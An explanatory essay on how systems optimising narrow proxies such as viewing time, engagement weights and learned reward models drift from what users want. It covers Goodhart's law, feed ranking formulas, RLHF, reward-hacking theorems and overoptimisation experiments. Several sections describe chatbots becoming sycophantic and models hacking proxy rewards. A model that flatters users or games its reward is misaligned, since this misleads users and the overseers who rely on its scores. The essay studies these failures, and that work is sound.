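# How systems that optimise a narrow metric drift from what their users want

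## What does it mean for an optimiser to drift from what its users want?

Engineers who build online services and chatbots often choose a metric that the service can record, such as minutes watched or the share of replies that people rate well, and set an automated process to increase it. Economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have all asked whether optimising the metric can, by itself, make a service drift from what its users would want on reflection, even if nobody at the company designed it to. They disagree about how much of the trouble with feeds and chatbots this explains.

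Suppose engineers train a video feed only to increase viewing time, and one user says they want to learn the guitar and be asleep by eleven. At first the feed helps, because the user watches chord lessons and it shows more of them. But halfway through a good lesson, the user puts down the phone to pick up the guitar, and viewing stops. A compilation of guitarists falling off stages doesn't prompt the user to stop and practise, and at ten to eleven it keeps a tired person watching longer than a lesson on barre chords would. A few months later, the user has learned a lot about famous guitarists' feuds but can play only three chords, and goes to bed at half past twelve.

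Besides its users, the system has an operator, the company or person that deploys it, chooses its metric and can change or withdraw it. The operator of a free video feed mostly wants advertising revenue. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these numbers represent attention they can sell, so the feeds serve advertisers first and users second. Still, the operator doesn't necessarily want anyone awake at half past twelve, because a user who sleeps badly, blames the app and deletes it earns the company nothing.

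An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. In the example, it is the ranking model together with the training that keeps adjusting it. It has no wishes, so "what the optimiser wants" is only shorthand for what raises its score. An optimiser does not have to be software. Companies run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare their metrics. A company that does this every week and keeps whichever version wins is also running an optimiser, with people carrying out part of the process.

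Viewing time is the feed's proxy objective, the measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what its users want. Divergence is the gap between what the optimised system delivers and what its users want, and drift means that optimisation opens or widens that gap. A proxy can also fail the operator. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

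### What a person wants and what a service can record

Engagement is recorded use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and return visits. An operator can see straight away whether a user watched a video, but it cannot trace next year's revenue back to the decision to show it. As Narayanan explains, every item in the feed produces this kind of immediate feedback, which is why almost every social media platform ranks mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement then has to serve as a proxy for both the company's long-term income and the user's satisfaction. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) gives the example of Google, which used hours spent on YouTube as a proxy for how happy people were with the videos.

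Whether that is a reasonable proxy depends on what "want" means, and three senses of it are in play.

A revealed preference is what we infer a person wants from what they do. The guitar student watched the compilation until half past twelve, so by this standard they wanted to. The standard has some merit, because people say flattering things about themselves, and someone who claims to want guitar lessons but never opens one has given fairly good evidence that they don't. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, here the guitar and the early night. A reflective preference is what the person would want after informed and unhurried thought.

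Stated preferences are only imperfect evidence of reflective ones. On a quiet Sunday, the student might conclude that the guitar was a passing fancy and that an hour of silly videos is the best part of the day. In that case, the feed served the student well even though it ignored what they said. The strongest criticism of feeds, that they fail people's reflective preferences, is also the hardest to prove because nobody can observe those preferences directly. Narayanan illustrates the problem with a TikTok user who dwells on an angry video, enjoying it in the moment but regretting it later. Swipes and pauses record the enjoyment but not the regret. Months of using the feed may also have changed what the student wants, which is called a preference shift, so even their Sunday conclusion may be partly a product of the system.

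Stated preferences can at least be measured. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values. The researchers then compared each user's feed of posts from accounts they had chosen to follow with their "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts into "For You" if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them. The feed therefore diverged from what users said they valued. A defender of revealed preference can reply that people evidently enjoy arguments more than they admit in surveys.

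### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies comes from monetary policy and predates any feed. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Of the several ways to measure it, each country picked the one that had so far tracked national income most steadily. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of the original paper), the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts the results, which he found troublesome.

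Goodhart presented that paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once it is made a target. In Goodhart's words, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of the old relationships between money and income had weakened by 1975. The oil shock and the property bust could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. Goodhart also says there that the law was meant as a throwaway joke and was based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

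The version most people know came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was adapting a line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and stronger, since it drops the "tend to". The Back of Mind blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that it can't be right as it stands, and the guitar feed supports this. For the first few weeks, viewing time was both the target and a decent guide to which lessons the student found useful. It became a poor guide once the easy gains had run out and the remaining ways to add minutes had little to do with learning.

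Before 2012, as Narayanan recounts, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clicks had presumably been some guide to interest, but under this ranking clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, became widespread. YouTube then switched to watch time, which is still a proxy for interest but a better one, because viewers misled by a thumbnail tend to leave.

Goodhart's explanation was that people change their behaviour when someone sets a target for them, as video makers do when they design thumbnails for clicks. The guitar feed can go wrong without any such response, because the optimiser searches thousands of existing videos for the ones with the most minutes in them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, therefore treat the law as several distinct failures, and researchers studying proxies have since tried to establish formally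 when each occurs.

### How a feed ranks, and how a chatbot learns from ratings

X has published much of its ranking code, so its feed makes a good specimen. In documentation for the code, X (2026) sets out the sequence. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. It filters out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model then looks at what the user has liked, replied to and shared in the past, and predicts for each candidate the probability of each action the user might take. A formula combines the predictions:

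Score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Actions such as likes and replies have positive weights in a post's score, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed, after some adjustments for variety.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 X published the weights it actually uses. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives a friend's holiday photo a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives the photo a score of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A provocative political post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and ranks above the photo. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance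 that this user will report the political post, its score drops to −0.014 and the photo ranks higher. JOPR warns against concluding that X values one reply as much as ten likes, because the weights partly compensate for how rare each action is.

The guitar feed is simpler because the model only has to predict minutes watched. Suppose the student has a 30% chance of opening the chord lesson and would watch six minutes of it, and a 50% chance of opening the compilation and would watch ten. The expected viewing times are 1.8 and 5 minutes, so the compilation goes on top. The calculation leaves out the student's bedtime, and it doesn't require an explanation of why a tired student would keep watching. Narayanan explains that most recommendation systems in effect work out how similar users engaged with similar items, so it is enough that other people who watched lessons in the evening stayed up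 for the compilation. On most platforms users engage with less than 1% of what the system recommends, so the predictions are poor for any one person. But they are accurate in aggregate, and a small advantage repeated over millions of users raises the metric.

Chatbots reach a similar position through a different process, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) outlines. People first rate a chatbot's replies, often by choosing the better of two. Engineers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. In a common version, the reward model gives each reply a score, and the larger the difference between two scores, the higher the probability it assigns to a rater choosing the higher-scoring reply. The chatbot then produces many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot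 to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The chatbot's proxy is two steps from the goal. The reward model approximates what raters approve of, and what raters approve of approximates what is good for the person asking. Either approximation can fail. If raters tend to score agreement higher, training strengthens agreement, and the result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. If a user asks such a chatbot whether learning three chords in several months is decent progress, it will probably say yes with enthusiasm.

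### Three situations that look alike from outside

At 11:40 the student is still watching. Three quite different accounts of the company could fit what they see on the screen.

In one case, the operator wants the behaviour. A manager decides that growth will come from late-night viewing, and has the team start each video automatically and hide the clock. Narayanan holds that something like this is normal in the industry. On this account, platforms deliberately rely on users' automatic, unconsidered choices, call this "frictionless design", and treat second thoughts as a problem to solve. This is good evidence that companies want users to pause less, but the phrase alone doesn't show that they want people to lose sleep.

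In another case, the operator wants only the metric, and the behaviour follows without anyone at the company intending it. Narayanan gives the example of online adverts that show earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates on adverts are so low that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advert counts as a success, and the metric doesn't count the people who were repelled. Narayanan calls this explanation almost certain, though it is an inference and not a finding from company records. Narayanan adds that advertisers have learned to exploit the effect, so someone did mean those pictures to be disgusting, even if the operator of the ad system did not.

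Facebook is a better-documented case. In 2018 it began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family. The formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, the opposite of what it had said it wanted. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

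In the remaining story, the operator learns of the behaviour and keeps it. An analyst notices that people who ask for an early night aren't getting one. The company tests a pause at eleven, sees viewing time fall, and drops the pause. Narayanan also reports that Facebook did something similar in early 2021. It surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model on the answers, and found that posts with wide reach were more often bad. The first version of the model pushed such posts down, but people opened the app less often. Facebook then deployed a weaker version. It had partly acted on what it learned, and I suspect most real cases are similarly mixed.

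Goodhart noticed the same temptation among monetary authorities. Once they have set a target, they like to show that they have met it, and they may go easy on people who manipulate the figures. An unforeseen by-product of optimisation can also become a decision, with no change in what users see, once someone with the power to stop it has read an analyst's memo about it and done nothing. The problem of attribution is working out how much of a behaviour comes from the optimisation and how much from the operator's decisions, which usually takes evidence from inside the company.

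In all three stories somebody chose the metric. At X, people decide how much a reply counts, and the model learns how likely a reply is. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and left the model to judge relevance, but the weights are constants in a configuration file, and JOPR found that X had added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other. Saying that a feed came to keep its users up "without deliberate design" means that nobody set out to produce that behaviour, but the choice of viewing time as the target was a deliberate business decision.

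Narayanan describes a common attitude among engineers that the algorithm knows best. If someone suggests that a feed should show more work-related posts during office hours, such an engineer might answer that nobody has the right to decide this for users, who may secretly want to goof off, and that if they don't, this will show up in the data. But the data are clicks and minutes spent, and the engineers have already made a decision for users by letting those measures settle the matter.

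## Can a measure that tracks users' goals lead away from them once it is maximised?

It can, and nobody involved has to want it to. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways it happens into four variants of Goodhart's law, and a video feed can suffer from all of them:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. The video at the top of the feed is there partly because the model overestimated how long people would watch it.
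- Extremal: a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among people who watch for twenty minutes a night, the ones who watch longest may well be the happiest with the feed, but that is no guide to someone who watches for five hours.
- Causal: the operator raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. Viewers who like a lesson tend to start the next one, so the operator makes the next one start by itself, and viewing time goes up without anyone liking the lessons more.
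- Adversarial: other people respond to the metric for reasons of their own. A guitar teacher stretches a four-minute lesson to twelve because the feed ranks by minutes.

The adversarial variant involves intent, though it is the teacher's rather than the operator's. Regressional and extremal failures require only a search through existing items, so they are the clearest test of whether divergence can arise without anyone's intent.

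### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a feed chooses from 1,000 videos and shows the one with the highest score. Each video's score is S = V + Z, where V is its true value to the user and Z is measurement error. The feed can use only S. V and Z are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of a thousand standard normal draws averages about 3.2, so that is what the user would get if the feed could rank by V itself. The scores are more spread out than the values, with a standard deviation of √2, and the top score averages about 4.6. To find how much of that is value, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this kind of noise. When both means are zero it reduces to:

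E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

The two variances are equal here, so half the winning score is value and half is luck. The user gets about 2.3.

Anyone who believed the 4.6 would be disappointed, but the user isn't harmed, because a video picked at random would have been worth 0 on average. Searching harder also keeps helping. With a million candidates, the top score averages about 6.9 and that video's true value about 3.4. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this effect with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of whatever looks best to turn out worse than it looked, and concludes that even weak optimisation makes the result more likely to miss its target. That is fair if the target is the predicted score, but in this example optimisation increases the user's benefit at every step.

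*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In this case the feed should halve every score. That corrects its predictions but doesn't change which videos it picks, because the scores stay in the same order. The order can change only if some scores are noisier than others, since noisier scores should be reduced more. For example, the score of a new video with twelve viewers should be reduced more than that of a video with a million.

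### Leaving out something that competes for the same hours

The metric does real harm only if its errors are less random. Suppose the guitar student has ten free hours a week, spends *a* of them on the feed and *b* practising, and gets a value of √a + √b. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first hour of either activity is worth more than the ninth. The metric counts only *a*.

| Hours on the feed (a) | Hours practising (b) | Value to the student |
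|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between two and five hours, the feed's score and the student's value rise together, because another hour of watching is worth more than the hour of practice it displaces. Beyond five hours, it is worth less. At eight hours the student is back where they began, and at ten they are clearly worse off. The feed records every hour of watching (*a*) correctly, and the student values each one. The harm arises because the score leaves out practice (*b*), which draws on the same ten hours.

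Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn this into a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then gradually moves the world towards the highest proxy score that the constraint allows. The model assumes nothing else about how the machine works.

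Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the metric includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster. The student's floor is zero hours of practice, and the value stops falling at 3.16. The second theorem concerns when optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a change that goes far enough in any direction must make the world either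 impossible or undesirable. It is sufficient that utility and resource costs are both sums over the attributes, that the utility each attribute adds per unit of resource falls towards zero, and that its cost never shrinks towards zero.

Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms illustrates the effect of a low floor. The student's value then starts at 2.77, peaks at 3.22 when *a* is five, and falls without limit as practice approaches zero hours.

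Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed starts out chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. Utility here reflects the preferences of a designer who cares about the community as well as revenue. An operator who cared only about revenue would not consider the outcome a loss, although users would be just as badly affected.

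### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask for the much stronger guarantee that a higher proxy score can never mean a worse result. They compare policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, and otherwise it is unhackable.

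"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, despite omitting the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. So omissions can be harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

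Even if a proxy never ranks a worse option above a better one, it can mislead a system that can choose between options at random. Suppose a feed can show a guitar lesson worth 10 to the student, a documentary worth 8 or a prank video worth 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 0 and 0. The proxy gives the documentary and the prank the same score, but it ranks no video above a better one. A feed that shows the lesson one time in ten and the prank otherwise averages 1 on the proxy and 1 in true value. A feed that always shows the documentary scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 8. An optimiser choosing between these two feeds by proxy score would pick the first, even though it is worth less to the student.

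Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite list of policies, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is informative but imperfect.

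The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable even if no realistic training process would reach the policies that make it so. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with true reward under a base policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. Hacking then means that the optimised system earns less true reward than the base policy did.

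Even a strong correlation leaves room for this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot has three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the chatbot produces it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is a weighted average of true acceptability (60%) and a spurious feature (40%) that is very strong in reply 3. Over the chatbot's normal output, the proxy correlates strongly with acceptability, at about 0.88. But reply 3 has the highest proxy score, so a chatbot that always maximises the proxy always gives that reply. Its acceptability is 0.4, compared with an average of 0.74 before optimisation.

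The damage depends on how hard the system searches. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot drafts n replies and sends the one that the reward model scores highest. With four drafts, the average acceptability in this example rises to 0.84, because reply 3 seldom turns up and the selection mostly weeds out reply 2. With nineteen or more drafts, the average is lower than with no selection, and with a hundred it is 0.47.

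### Why a penalty for straying may not help

Engineers know that reward models have flaws, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback they usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x, and P(x) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as training favours replies that the original model rarely gives. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

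Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. As an invented example, suppose the original model produces a reply with an error above t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one reply in a billion. If training raises that to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least a point, while the divergence from the original model is only about 0.013. If training instead makes errors above a million occur in one reply in a million, the average reward again rises by at least a point, but the divergence is only about 0.00003.

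So the reward can rise while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all replies stay the same, so users get roughly what the original model gave them. If the errors were normally distributed, raising the reward this way by changing one reply in a thousand would require a divergence of about 500, which the penalty would prevent.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

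Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for text with extremely high rewards found none with enough reward to justify its divergence.

The weak point is the assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of a reply's true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad replies exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores go to middling replies with large positive errors, even though the proxy's errors average zero and have light tails. Searching harder only finds middling replies with larger errors.

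### The curves of 2022 and what has happened to them since

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then all at OpenAI, measured how true reward changes over the course of an optimisation. Paying people to rate every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

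R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty). In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at choosing the best of about 150 replies, and choosing from more lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

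Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and at any given distance from the original model it brought no measurable gain in the gold score. If the proxies' only flaw had been independent noise, as in the example of the thousand videos, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures, in which training pushes replies outside the range the proxy was trained to judge.

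The experiment used models that are small by today's standards, and a gold model stood in for human raters. It therefore did not measure the additional gap that arises if human raters prefer replies that only appear to meet their needs.

Training methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, appear to show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline.

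Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address a question the 2022 paper left open, which is how far to optimise given the amount of preference data. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most of the order of √min(log M, K). K should therefore grow only as fast as log M, because increasing it further does not raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

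They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The test therefore gives little basis for choosing between √log M and log M. Either way, peak reward rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues observe that the whole problem behaves much like using noisy evidence to pick the best of many independent normal draws, as in the example of the thousand videos.

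Optimising a proxy doesn't always improve the true goal at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence had only reached about 0.007, so a penalty on it would have barely changed. Eighty-four examples is a small sample, but accuracy also fell on 320 examples tested before and after training, where 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

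*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among a model's replies, including best-of-n. It proposes hedging, which means tuning the selection to rely less on very high proxy scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes further and describes the widening gap between proxy and true reward as a "structural guarantee".

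Maximising a measure that tracks users' goals can lead away from them, but it does not always do so. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible courses for true reward: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. It also gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong everywhere but does no harm. A feed that overestimates every video by three minutes still ranks them all correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the items that optimisation selects.

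### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The theorem on omitted attributes assumes a fixed proxy and an optimiser that pursues it to the limit. In practice, operators do change their metrics, as YouTube did with clicks and Facebook with reshares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the proxy can work if, at each stage, the person counts the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Near the current state, any increase in such a proxy raises the person's utility, as long as the machine doesn't lower omitted attributes for no gain. For the student, the proxy would count hours on the feed only until *a* reaches five.

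But the person revising the metric has to know that practice matters, and has to check often enough to catch problems before the system does damage. An operator who revises the metric only when revenue dips is responding to lost revenue rather than to whether the system still serves users' goals.

Scarcity can also fail to hold, at least for a while. If the student used to spend half an hour hunting for a decent lesson, a feed that finds one immediately leaves more time for both watching and practice. Once that saved time is used up, more watching means less practice. In the long run, hours are scarce enough to meet the theorem's condition. A feed can therefore serve people well for its first few years and badly later, even if the metric and the good intentions behind it stay the same.

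Another solution is to prevent the machine from changing the attributes that the metric omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those attributes are fixed, and the proxy assigns the remaining attributes the same value as the person does, any increase in the proxy also increases the person's utility. A feed that switches itself off at eleven protects the student's sleep in this way, but not guitar practice at eight. Somebody has to think of each thing worth protecting, and if the designers could list them all, they could have included them in the metric.

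A feed can also only choose among videos that people have made. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the opposite extreme, an agent capable enough to bring about almost any outcome its environment allows. They prove that, under certain conditions, maximising a fixed objective based on outcomes leads such an agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their basic model, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. This is the assumption most worth doubting, because human preferences are not like that. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value and argue that the conclusion still holds, but the clusters are still independent of each other.

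The same paper has a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what the designer wants, some proxy optimised at some moderate strength does better than acting with no information. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the strength, so an engineer would have to find both by testing.

The ten-hour example understates the feed's harm in one way, because it assumes that each recorded hour is worth something to the student. People also click on impulse, and then the metric may mismeasure even the wants it covers. The example overstates the harm in another way, because a student who notices that the guitar is going unused can delete the app, a limit on the harm that the theorem leaves out. The operator may not notice anything until the student leaves, because going from four hours to five helps the student and going from nine to ten hurts them,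 but both add one hour to viewing time.

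## Why do people's clicks and choices misreport what they want?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms watch what people consume and conclude that they want more of it. The paper compares platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats nearly all of it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, the host could usually conclude safely that they wanted more.

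The ten-hour example left out viewing that is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues include it and ask when a session's length is still a good guide to its value.

### A user with two selves

Their model gives the user an impulsive self, which reacts to the video that has just ended, and a deliberative self, which thinks ahead. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user watches the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the deliberative self chooses whether to keep watching or leave. The deliberative self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose there.

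Four numbers describe the situation:

- p, the moreishness of the content: the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive self.
- q, its span: the probability, after each video, that the deliberative self still wants more. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further videos.
- v, its value: what a video is worth on average to the deliberative self while the interest lasts.
- W, the outside option: what the user could have got from doing something else in that time.

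A session then has two parts. While the deliberative self is still interested, the user watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. After that, the user would like to leave but can't until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs the user W, because the time is gone and nothing has come of it. Adding the two parts gives the expected engagement, T, and the expected utility, S:

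T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S comes out negative, the user doesn't open the app at all, and both are zero.

The platform can measure how long a session lasts (T) but not how happy the user is with it (S). If the videos aren't moreish (p is zero) and the value per video stays the same, this hardly matters, because a longer session always means a happier user. But moreishness makes sessions longer and users less happy.

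### Chips, salad and padded lessons

Suppose that the time one video takes is worth 1 to the guitar student if they spend it practising, so W = 1. Here are five feeds the platform might offer, with invented numbers:

| Feed | p | q | v | Expected videos (T) | Net value to the student (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Salad | 0 | 6/7 | 1.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Chips | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
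| More chips | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded lessons | 0 | 9/10 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

The salad feed holds the student's considered interest for longer. The chips feed is no more interesting than the starting feed, but its videos are harder to stop watching. If the platform runs an A/B test of either against the starting feed, it sees sessions lengthen from five videos to seven, even though the salad feed makes the student better off and the chips feed takes away four-fifths of the benefit.

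If the videos were slightly more moreish, the student would expect opening the app to leave them worse off, and would stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net benefit. Engagement rises with moreishness for as long as the user keeps visiting, so the optimiser raises moreishness until the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then loses the user, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who announces that they are deleting their account.

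Padded instructional videos harm users without appealing to impulse. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone searching for how to pair AirPods with a phone. One good video would answer the question, but a series of poor ones would make the session longer.

A theorem shows that these are the only two ways to go wrong. If the most engaging feed available differs in both engagement and utility from the feed that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per video. If it isn't more moreish, its extra length can only come from a longer span. If the extra videos were at least as valuable, the user would be better off with them, and the other feed wouldn't be the best one. So the value per video must be lower.

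Moreish videos aren't necessarily bad. Suppose that whatever makes a video hard to put down also makes it more worth watching, so that v = 1.5 + p, with q still at 4/5. As a platform raises p to increase engagement, the student's benefit first rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 at p = 0.55, where a session averages 6.2 videos. Engagement keeps rising until p = 0.87, where a session averages 11.9 videos and the benefit has fallen to zero.

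Another theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a fairly safe target. Suppose that no available feed has a moreishness above ε, and that the value per video always lies within δ of some figure v₀. Then the utility of the most engaging feed falls short of the best possible by no more than

2δT* + ε(v₀ + δ)/(1 − ε)

where T* is the expected session length on the best feed. If the salad feed is the best on offer, with ε = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and v₀ = 1.5, the student loses at most 0.17 out of 3.5. Engagement works well, then, when nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally worthwhile. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that calculus tutorials may be like this, since the one with the most views might just be the best.

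In this deliberately simple model, each video is an independent draw and watching it has no effect on what the user will enjoy tomorrow, which rules out habit and changes in preference.

### An operator with good intentions

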